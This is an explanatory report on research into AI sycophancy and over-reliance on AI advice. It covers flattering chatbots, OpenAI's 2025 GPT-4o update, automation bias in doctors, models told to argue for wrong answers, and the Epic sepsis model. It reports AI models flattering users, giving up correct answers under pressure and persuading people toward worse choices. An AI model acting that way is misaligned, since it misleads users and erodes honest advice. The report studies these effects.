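In the live chats, the sycophantic version raised people's belief that they were in the right by 25%, lowered their willingness to make amends by 10% and raised their intention to use it again by 13%. The effects on how people saw the conflict were about twice as large in the first experiment, probably because people know far more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic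 ones.

The 0.61-point effect on intention to return is modest, about 0.3 standard deviations judging by the paper's confidence intervals. If we picked one person at random from each group in the live chats, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be keener to return about 59% of the time. A company with hundreds of millions of users would notice a difference of that size, though an individual user wouldn't.

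Changing the reply's tone had no detectable effect on how much people thought they were in the right or wanted to make repairs. When told the reply came from a human rather than an AI, people rated it higher, by 0.64 points for quality and 1.09 for integrity, and were more eager to return. But the reply influenced their view of the conflict just as much when they thought it came from an AI and trusted it less, so distrusting an advisor seems to be poor protection against its advice.

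Participants also didn't see which version was biased; Stanford University reports that they rated the two as equally objective. In three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Someone looking for an impartial advisor could therefore end up with a sycophantic one.

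Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved, and left out a neutral one because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also had no group without a chatbot, as Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic than they would have been without it. And since nobody knows who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, the critical chatbot must sometimes have given the worse advice.

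### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday in response to its behaviour, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

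OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them on things like correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the thumbs signal may not have been the only cause.

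User approval also helped the update get through OpenAI's checks. The company tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

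The New York Times investigated the episode in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). According to a summary by The Decoder, a test version called "HH" beat the other versions because users came back more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone had warned about it. If so, OpenAI had seen users return more often to a sycophantic model, as participants in Cheng and colleagues' later study said they would, although HH may have differed from the other versions in more than sycophancy.

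OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when users like the model.

### How ratings shape the next model

Training on users' ratings can make a model more agreeable, and users may then prefer it, use it more and supply more ratings. This can happen even if no one wants flattery. Suppose users are right in 60% of the disputes they describe, and can't tell when they are wrong. They give a thumbs-up to 80% of replies that agree with them and 50% of replies that don't. An assistant that always agrees gets 80% approval. A candid assistant that is never mistaken agrees 60% of the time and gets 68% (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50). Training on these ratings would favour the assistant that always agrees, even though it is wrong in 40% of disputes.

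Now suppose the users are programmers who run the code and find out when the assistant has endorsed a mistake. If they give a thumbs-up to only 20% of those replies, the agreeable assistant's approval falls to 56%, well below the candid one's. So training on ratings can make a model accurate where users find out whether its answers were right, and agreeable where they don't. Leaderboard votes can have the same effect if developers tune their models to win them.

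Switching to another company's assistant may not help much, because its maker probably faces the same incentives. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies. In each message, the user described a decision and said which way they were leaning. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

But the loop doesn't seem to be escalating. Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024, even though companies have had plenty of ratings to train on. Companies may be deliberately limiting sycophancy, as OpenAI says it now does, or users may already have as much agreement as they want.

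### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Customers protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) says that some of them needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The version they wanted back had a reputation for people-pleasing even without the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier.

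Flattery explains only part of the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), an analysis of 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign, found emotional attachment to the model in 27% of them. Other users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it, and some objected on principle to losing the choice. These posts come from people who cared enough to protest, so they are weak evidence of what most users preferred.

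OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Fortune put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption is probably too low, since ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. The 0.1% also understates the model's appeal, because most users weren't paying and so couldn't choose it. If one user in twenty was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o.

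OpenAI says the protesters' feedback also "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have more personality and let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. If those controls change only the tone, a user could have a friendly assistant that still tells her when she is wrong.

### Flattering or candid: what people pick

Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return to the only chatbot they had tried, so participants never chose between chatbots. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came closer to observing such a choice in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

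People who picked the agreeable chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say its advice was the most objective. Many of those who picked the agreeable chatbot may therefore have known what they were choosing, even if they didn't foresee the downsides.

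Conlon and Schwardmann got a different result when the choice had consequences. About 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much of $3 to give a stranger, some of them after talking to a chatbot. One version of the chatbot had an ordinary level of sycophancy, with 62% of its arguments supporting the user's leaning, while a more sycophantic version had 77%. Participants then said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation, knowing that the researchers would act on some of these choices. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more sycophantic one again. That difference could be chance, but any preference for the more sycophantic version is probably very small.

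These results are compatible if people like the usual amount of agreement but don't want more. Ibrahim and colleagues made the alternatives unusually reserved by stripping validating language from the neutral chatbot and telling the challenging one to find flaws. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount of sycophancy with a larger amount. The subject probably matters too, since people need less sympathy when dividing $3 than when describing a quarrel.

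Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, a more candid version and two that were more sycophantic than the default. On a five-point scale, the candid version scored 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the default. Yu and Rau (2026) found in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* that trust and perceived competence rise with validation up to a point and then fall.

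The approval ratings gave no hint of how reliable the four versions were. In a separate test, Naveed and Fain had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer:

| Version | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after repeated pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 53% | 82% |
| Default | 54% | 60% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so the numbers can be compared only within a column. All four versions had about the same level of knowledge, and an ordinary benchmark would have ranked them equally. But if the translator hoped to deduct her rent and kept disputing a correct "no", the strongly sycophantic version would probably change its answer.

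Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the candid version for disagreeing or for how it disagreed, because their instructions changed both. If people disliked its manner, a company could make a candid assistant popular by making it more tactful.

### Longer use

Flattery could become tiresome, so a single conversation may exaggerate its appeal. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Participants who used a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version. The sycophantic version continued to be rated the most helpful, and its users felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70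 out of 7).

Three weeks is still short compared with years of use, and these chatbots stored no memory of earlier conversations, though commercial assistants often do. Dana Calacci, who studies the social effects of AI at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*).

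### When validation is what the user wants

It can be reasonable to want an assistant that takes your side. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions. They found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often deliberately seek affirmation from a chatbot, and argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. A person who wants comfort and picks a comforting assistant has chosen well. Repairing a relationship isn't always good, so becoming less willing to do it isn't always harmful.

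This defence doesn't cover people who want a judgment. Cheng's participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in *quality*, and some called them "fair" or "honest". If someone asks whether she should apologise, gets sympathy and mistakes it for an impartial opinion, she hasn't received what she asked for.

Ordinary sycophancy may do less damage than these results suggest, at least to some decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot with people who hadn't used a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had expected it to drive them apart. The more sycophantic version brought people no closer together than having no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot also made answers slightly more accurate on tasks with a right answer. A biased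 advisor can still tell people something they didn't know, and users may partly allow for the bias.

### Warning users about sycophancy

If users can't see that an assistant is sycophantic, someone could tell them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners above the chat. The first said only that the chatbot was AI, and had no detectable effect. The second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

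The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot and reduced people's intention to return by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. That is a third to a half of what sycophancy had added in the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, which used nearly the same procedure. But the warnings had no reliable effect on people's belief that they were in the right or on their willingness to make repairs. Sycophancy had raised that belief by about 0.6 standard deviations, and the warnings lowered it by less than 0.1, which could be chance.

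Such a warning may therefore be more useful before someone chooses an assistant than during the conversation. The experiment didn't test this, because participants saw the banner only after the researchers had assigned them a chatbot, and they couldn't switch to a candid one.

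## Failing to notice wrong advice

A user can learn from experience that an assistant gives bad advice only if she notices some of its mistakes. In experiments, doctors, students and investors missed many of the assistant's mistakes, and the ones they caught often had little effect on how much they relied on it afterwards.

### Automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI advice about infectious diseases, says autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because people became complacent and imperfect guidance impaired their decisions. It quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argue that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think through all the information they have.

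The bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, an error of commission, or to miss something the software didn't flag, an error of omission. For example, a doctor might prescribe a drug because a machine misread a heart trace, or overlook a tumour because the software didn't mark it. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary medication.

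Errors of omission are probably harder to learn from than false statements. A user may later find out that a statement was false, but has nothing to check if an assistant never mentions a tax deduction.

### Radiologists and planted errors

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in medical AI, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

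*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Part of each gap may come from correct suggestions improving accuracy, since these figures include no comparison with radiologists working without AI.

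These radiologists could judge the AI's reliability only by how often their own ratings disagreed with it. When the AI was right, inexperienced radiologists chose a wrong category, and so disagreed with it, on about 20% of mammograms. When it was wrong, they disagreed on at least 20%, because they chose the right category that often and some of their wrong ratings may also have differed from the AI's. But if most of their wrong ratings followed the AI, they disagreed with it hardly more often when it was wrong than when it was right, and had almost no way to tell that it was unreliable. Very experienced radiologists had much better evidence, since they disagreed with the AI on 18% of mammograms when it was right and at least 46% when it was wrong.

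Experience can sometimes protect people from wrong AI advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly marked as showing a bulging artery. Inexperienced readers called 63% of the wrongly marked scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so the study could have missed a small effect on the very experienced readers.

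*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (AuntMinnie) reports errors of omission in a study that measured where readers looked. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which gave them less chance of noticing the AI's mistake. They were not examining the image and then deferring to the AI.

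### Trained physicians and a faulty chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of whether wrong AI advice misleads physicians who have been trained to question it. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources. Half of the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

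Physicians given the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. Adjusting for other differences widened the gaps to 14 and 18 percentage points.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the faulty group were correct. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the faulty group's first choice was right about 30 to 37 percentage points less often on the other three. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably even larger.

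The trial shows that people who know a chatbot can be wrong, and have other sources at hand, still miss many of its errors. Because it had no group of untrained physicians, we don't know whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI, so we can't tell how much of the gap arose because the control group benefited from good advice.

### Assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people rely less on an AI after it has repeatedly given them wrong advice. None of the studies above tested this. Participants first answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be at the same size. The questions were so hard that people got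 about half right.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, which was a language model except in part of the fourth experiment. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched answers.

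Participants could question the advisor for up to five minutes, and the instructions warned them that it might not always be correct. Those who received feedback also saw the right answer after each conversation. The rest had to judge the advisor by its arguments rather than by how often it agreed with them, because in every group it agreed with participants on two of the first four questions.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Switched, advisor always right before | Switched, advisor right half the time | Switched, advisor always wrong before |
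|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: participant confident and right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: participant confident and right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| Experiment 4: participant confident, right half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

Without feedback, people followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right four times. In the third experiment, there was a 10-point difference in favour of the assistant that was always wrong, but this could easily be chance. That experiment is the strongest evidence that feedback matters, because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned its 420 participants to receive feedback or not, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times.

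Even with feedback, people learned less than they could have. Someone who has watched an assistant pick the wrong one of two answers four times in a row should become more confident in her own answer when it disagrees with her. Yet 61% of participants in the first experiment switched to the assistant's answer, while the researchers would have expected roughly 40% to switch if they were unsure and chose by chance.

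Participants without feedback detected some of the false answers. In the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them during the first four conversations, 83% accepted its answer if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. But rejecting those answers didn't make them more sceptical in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

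Participants' opinions of the assistant were a little more accurate than their behaviour. At the end of the second experiment, they rated how often it had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. Without feedback, the average was 3.0 for the assistant that had been right in all of the first four conversations, and 4.0 for both the one that had been right half the time and the one that had always been wrong. Participants had noticed that something was wrong but couldn't tell the last two apart. With feedback, the averages were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6, respectively. These opinions might affect whether someone keeps an assistant, but participants couldn't switch assistants in the experiments.

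The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants given the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Across all conversations, 83% of the participants advised by GPT-5 ended up with the answer it argued for, compared with 65% of those advised by humans. GPT-5 already had this advantage in the first conversation, before it had any track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it if they learn of mistakes. If so, someone who switches to an unfamiliar assistant will probably follow its advice from the first day.

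These experiments differed from ordinary use in ways that could make wrong advice either harder or easier to notice. Commercial assistants aren't usually designed to argue for false answers, and few would be wrong on every question. The participants in the first three experiments were students who earned nothing extra for correct answers, and the average conversation in the first experiment lasted just over a minute. People might check more carefully if their own money or health were at stake. But outside the laboratory, people rarely get feedback as quick or clear as a screen that displays the right answer.

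### Choosing between two funds

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested advice on a choice that involved real money and had one clearly correct answer. In an online experiment at the University of Bayreuth in Germany, participants divided an income of 100 units per period between a savings account and an index fund for six periods. They then chose one of two providers, whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

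If someone invests *x* units per period, her final fund is worth

(*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

The growth is the same for both providers, so the better one has the larger product of the first two terms. Provider A is better if 0.91 × (*x* − 2) is greater than 0.97 × (*x* − 6), which means *x* is below about 66.7. Someone who invests 45 units should choose A (39.1 against 37.8), and someone who invests 100 should choose B (91.2 against 89.2). The better provider returns more whatever the index does, so a preference for risk or safety couldn't justify choosing the worse one.

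The researchers randomly told a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to promote either the better or the worse provider. In a second version, they presented it as the bank's chatbot and told investors that someone playing the bank would earn a bonus depending on the investor's choice. Other investors took advice from another participant or from a professional financial advisor. Both kinds of human advisor earned a commission if the investor chose the provider they promoted. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider.

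| Source of advice | Chose the better provider when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better provider when the advisor promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional advisor | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Bad advice from the neutral chatbot was much worse than no advice, even for people who were good at the task. Among investors for whom B was the better choice, 87.7% picked it on their own, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted A. The bank's financial interest made no detectable difference. Professional advisors promoting the worse provider did almost as much damage as the chatbots, but that group had only 200 investors, too few to rank advisors against chatbots reliably.

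Investors who received bad advice were nearly as satisfied as those who received good advice. On a five-point scale, they rated the neutral chatbot's advice 4.08 on average when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that regulators or firms could use unusually low satisfaction as a reason to audit a chatbot. If individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of about one point, a firm would need roughly 145 ratings of each kind of advice to detect the 0.33-point difference reliably, so a customer could not detect it from her own rating alone.

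The investment's outcome wouldn't have helped her much either. The worse provider reduces the final value of a 100-unit investment by only 2.2%. In each period the index either rose by 30% or fell by 10%, so one good period instead of a bad one made the money already invested worth 44% more. A lucky investor who picked the worse provider would have ended up richer than an unlucky one who picked the better provider, and would have had no reason to complain about the chatbot.

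### Length and confident tone

A user who can't check an answer may judge it by how thorough and confident it sounds. These are unreliable signs, because a language model can argue fluently for a right or a wrong answer. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues collected, the model used less mathematics and appealed less often to general principles, such as scientific laws, when it argued for a false answer. It was also more likely to acknowledge the user's point before disagreeing. An attentive reader could in theory use these differences to spot wrong answers, but they may not appear when a model argues for a wrong answer by mistake.

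Length by itself doesn't seem to persuade people. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with more messages were no more persuasive, and slightly less so in the second experiment. Greubel and colleagues found no overall relation between an advisor's word count and whether the investor followed the advice. Whether the model argued for its answer at all mattered much more. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, 42% of people switched after a conversation with the model, but only 17% did after a one-line message stating its answer.

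Confident language doesn't explain why the chatbots were so persuasive in the Bayreuth experiment. The human advisors scored higher on average than the chatbots on a standard measure of confident, high-status wording, yet investors followed them less. The researchers also had GPT-5 mini, the model behind the chatbots, rate the transcripts without telling it who had written them. It gave the chatbots 6.22 out of 9 for persuasiveness and the humans 4.73. These ratings accounted for much of the difference in success, but a persuasiveness rating doesn't explain what made the chatbots persuasive.

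Even the sound of an AI's voice may matter less than designers hope. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, had 81 people choose a diagnosis for written symptoms and then hear an AI's recommendation in either a warm voice, with breaths and hesitations, or a flat, mechanical one. Participants clearly heard the difference between the voices, but it had no detectable effect on their decisions. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI disagreed with them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement also made them more confident.

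Agreement is a particular problem when the user is already wrong. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues call this false confirmation, a term from earlier research on pathologists. If the translator wrongly believes that she can deduct her rent and her assistant agrees, she has no reason to look further. She will probably remember the assistant as having been right.

In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuasion. When the model flattered the participant in its first message, the odds that the participant would adopt its answer were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign the flattery. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were no better at resisting the model, but those who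 enjoy thinking hard about problems were somewhat better.

### When people do stop trusting a system

People can also give up on an AI too quickly after seeing it make mistakes. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, seems to contradict automation bias. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject have found that people distrust and override algorithmic advice, even after learning that it is more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts such as physicians. A senior radiologist quoted second-hand in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* said that many colleagues had bad experiences with older detection software, which could have left them biased against AI.

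The two patterns are compatible, because an error can reduce people's trust in a system only if they know about it. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback revealed each mistake. Over the first four conversations, the share of people who gave in when the assistant disagreed with them fell from 77% to 54% if the assistant was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% if it was always wrong. In the second experiment, where nobody told participants about the mistakes, this share did not change consistently.

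Whether people notice an error in AI advice depends on how hard the advice is to check and how much they know about the subject. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that junior doctors and non-specialists accept more of its errors. Asking the system to explain its advice doesn't reliably help, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong recommendation more.

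A senior doctor could therefore reject a good new system because they remember an old program's false alarms, while a junior colleague at the same hospital follows a bad one. The hospital couldn't safely rely on either doctor's opinion when deciding which system to buy.

### Mistakes that never enter the record

A user's track record of an assistant contains only the mistakes she has noticed. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *d* is the share of those errors that she detects, and she never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one, then

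apparent error rate = *e* × *d*

Suppose assistant A is wrong 10% of the time, and a user notices half of its errors because they are obvious, such as a sum that doesn't add up. Assistant B is wrong 20% of the time, but its errors are plausible and she notices only one in ten. To her, A appears to be wrong 5% of the time and B only 2%. She would choose B, even though it is wrong twice as often, and more experience would make her more confident in that choice.

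If the translator is equally good at spotting both assistants' errors, the better one will still look better, but she will need far more answers to be sure. If she noticed every error, she would need about 700 answers from each assistant to distinguish accuracies of 71% and 64%. If she notices only a fifth of the errors, the assistants appear to have error rates of 5.8% and 7.2%, and she needs about 4,900 answers from each.

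Asking a second assistant can reveal errors that a user would otherwise miss. Suppose the translator asks both assistants the same yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 44% of the questions, and each time she will know that one of them is wrong. Both will be wrong on only 10%, whereas the better assistant alone would be wrong on 29%. Real assistants probably share more errors than this because developers train them on much of the same text.

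*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) describes an experiment in which 348 people made predictions, such as whether a stranger earned more than $50,000, with advice from one, three or five simple AI models. Each model was right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with small panels than with a single model, but larger panels brought no further gain. When the models agreed, people tended to rely on them too much. A single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement left people confused.

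If the two assistants disagreed, the translator would know which answers to check but not which assistant was better. She would still have to look up the tax rule or ask an accountant. Even if she checked only the disagreements, she could use the results to compare the two assistants.

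## Hospitals and the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops.

More than half of US hospitals use records software from Epic Systems. In 2017 the company launched the Epic sepsis model, which tries to predict sepsis. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes from data in the patient's record. It alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital sets.

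### A tool that came with the records software

Within a few years, hundreds of hospitals were using the model. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* counts 170 hospitals and care providers that had adopted it, some of which presumably run several hospitals.

Hospitals had many alternatives to Epic's model, at least on paper. *Bending the patient safety curve* cites a review that found more than 1,800 published studies of AI programs for predicting sepsis, but no program that had been widely adopted. It argues that Epic's model spread, without any published critical evaluation, because Epic put it into a package that hospitals already had. In effect, the company selling the model had also made it the default.

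Convenience was a sensible reason to adopt the model. A hospital that buys a tool from another company has to connect it to the records system and keep it working through every update. Some hospitals were also replacing a worse alert. The director of clinical chemistry at Saint Louis University Hospital told a conference that the hospital's previous alert, based on a short list of signs of inflammation, "fired all the time" (Aquino, 2019).

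Other influences had less to do with quality. Epic gave financial incentives to hospitals that used its algorithms, according to a STAT investigation summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The model didn't need Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review, and Pew Charitable Trusts notes that no formal system monitored its performance across hospitals. A hospital might therefore never learn that the model had performed poorly at another.

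### The test at Michigan

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They reviewed 38,455 stays at the university's hospital from 2018 and 2019 and compared the model's scores with what happened to the patients.

The model's discrimination at Michigan was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Discrimination, also called the area under the curve or AUC, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counting as half. Random scores would have an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ones 1. At 0.63, the model put about 37% of such pairs in the wrong order. The AUC differs from the share of patients the model classifies correctly, which also depends on the alert threshold and on how common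 sepsis is.

The alerts are easier to picture. The researchers used a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%), so it caught 843. For every 100 hospital stays, that works out to

- about 7 cases of sepsis, of which the model caught 2 and missed 4 or 5
- about 18 alerts, of which 16 were false alarms.

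The model alerted for 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it, so an alert roughly doubled the odds that a patient had sepsis. But because sepsis was uncommon, this only raised the probability from one in 15 to one in eight.

Doctors had already promptly treated most of the 843 patients the model caught, so it could have helped fewer patients than that number suggests. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 alerts.

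Checking every alert could still be worthwhile if staff keep doing it after dozens of false alarms. If a nurse needs five minutes per alert, 38 checks take about three hours, in exchange for a chance to treat a deadly illness sooner. But according to STAT, the model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

### How Epic arrived at a higher figure

Epic had developed and tested the model on about 405,000 patient encounters, so a small sample doesn't explain the gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the University of Michigan researchers, said in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used a different definition of sepsis and that its analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between departments and hospitals. It had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened,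 for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

A model trained on such data learns to predict what doctors have already noticed. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the patient's score, and the model could be credited with predicting what the doctor already suspected. The Michigan team therefore left out scores from after a clinician had intervened.

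The timing of the predictions makes a large difference. In a later study of 77,000 adults at Michigan, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from every stage of the hospital stay (University of Michigan, 2024). A hospital that saw only that figure in a brochure could not tell how many of the predictions came too late to be useful.

Michigan's result also didn't reliably predict how the model would perform at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version found discrimination ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients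 with several illnesses. External validation at one hospital can expose an exaggerated claim, but a hospital with different patients still needs its own test.

### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that a hospital should do first. It said that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid-response team that wants to catch more possible cases, while doctors and nurses on the wards should use a higher one. It also said that the model might have kept the 183 patients from being overlooked, and that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model (quoted at length in Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

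The point about the 183 patients is fair. The one about the threshold is weaker, because a hospital's choice of threshold doesn't change how well the model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than two-thirds of the cases, a trade-off Epic acknowledged in its statement. Tuning the model to local patients could have improved it, but some hospitals that did so told STAT it took at least a year.

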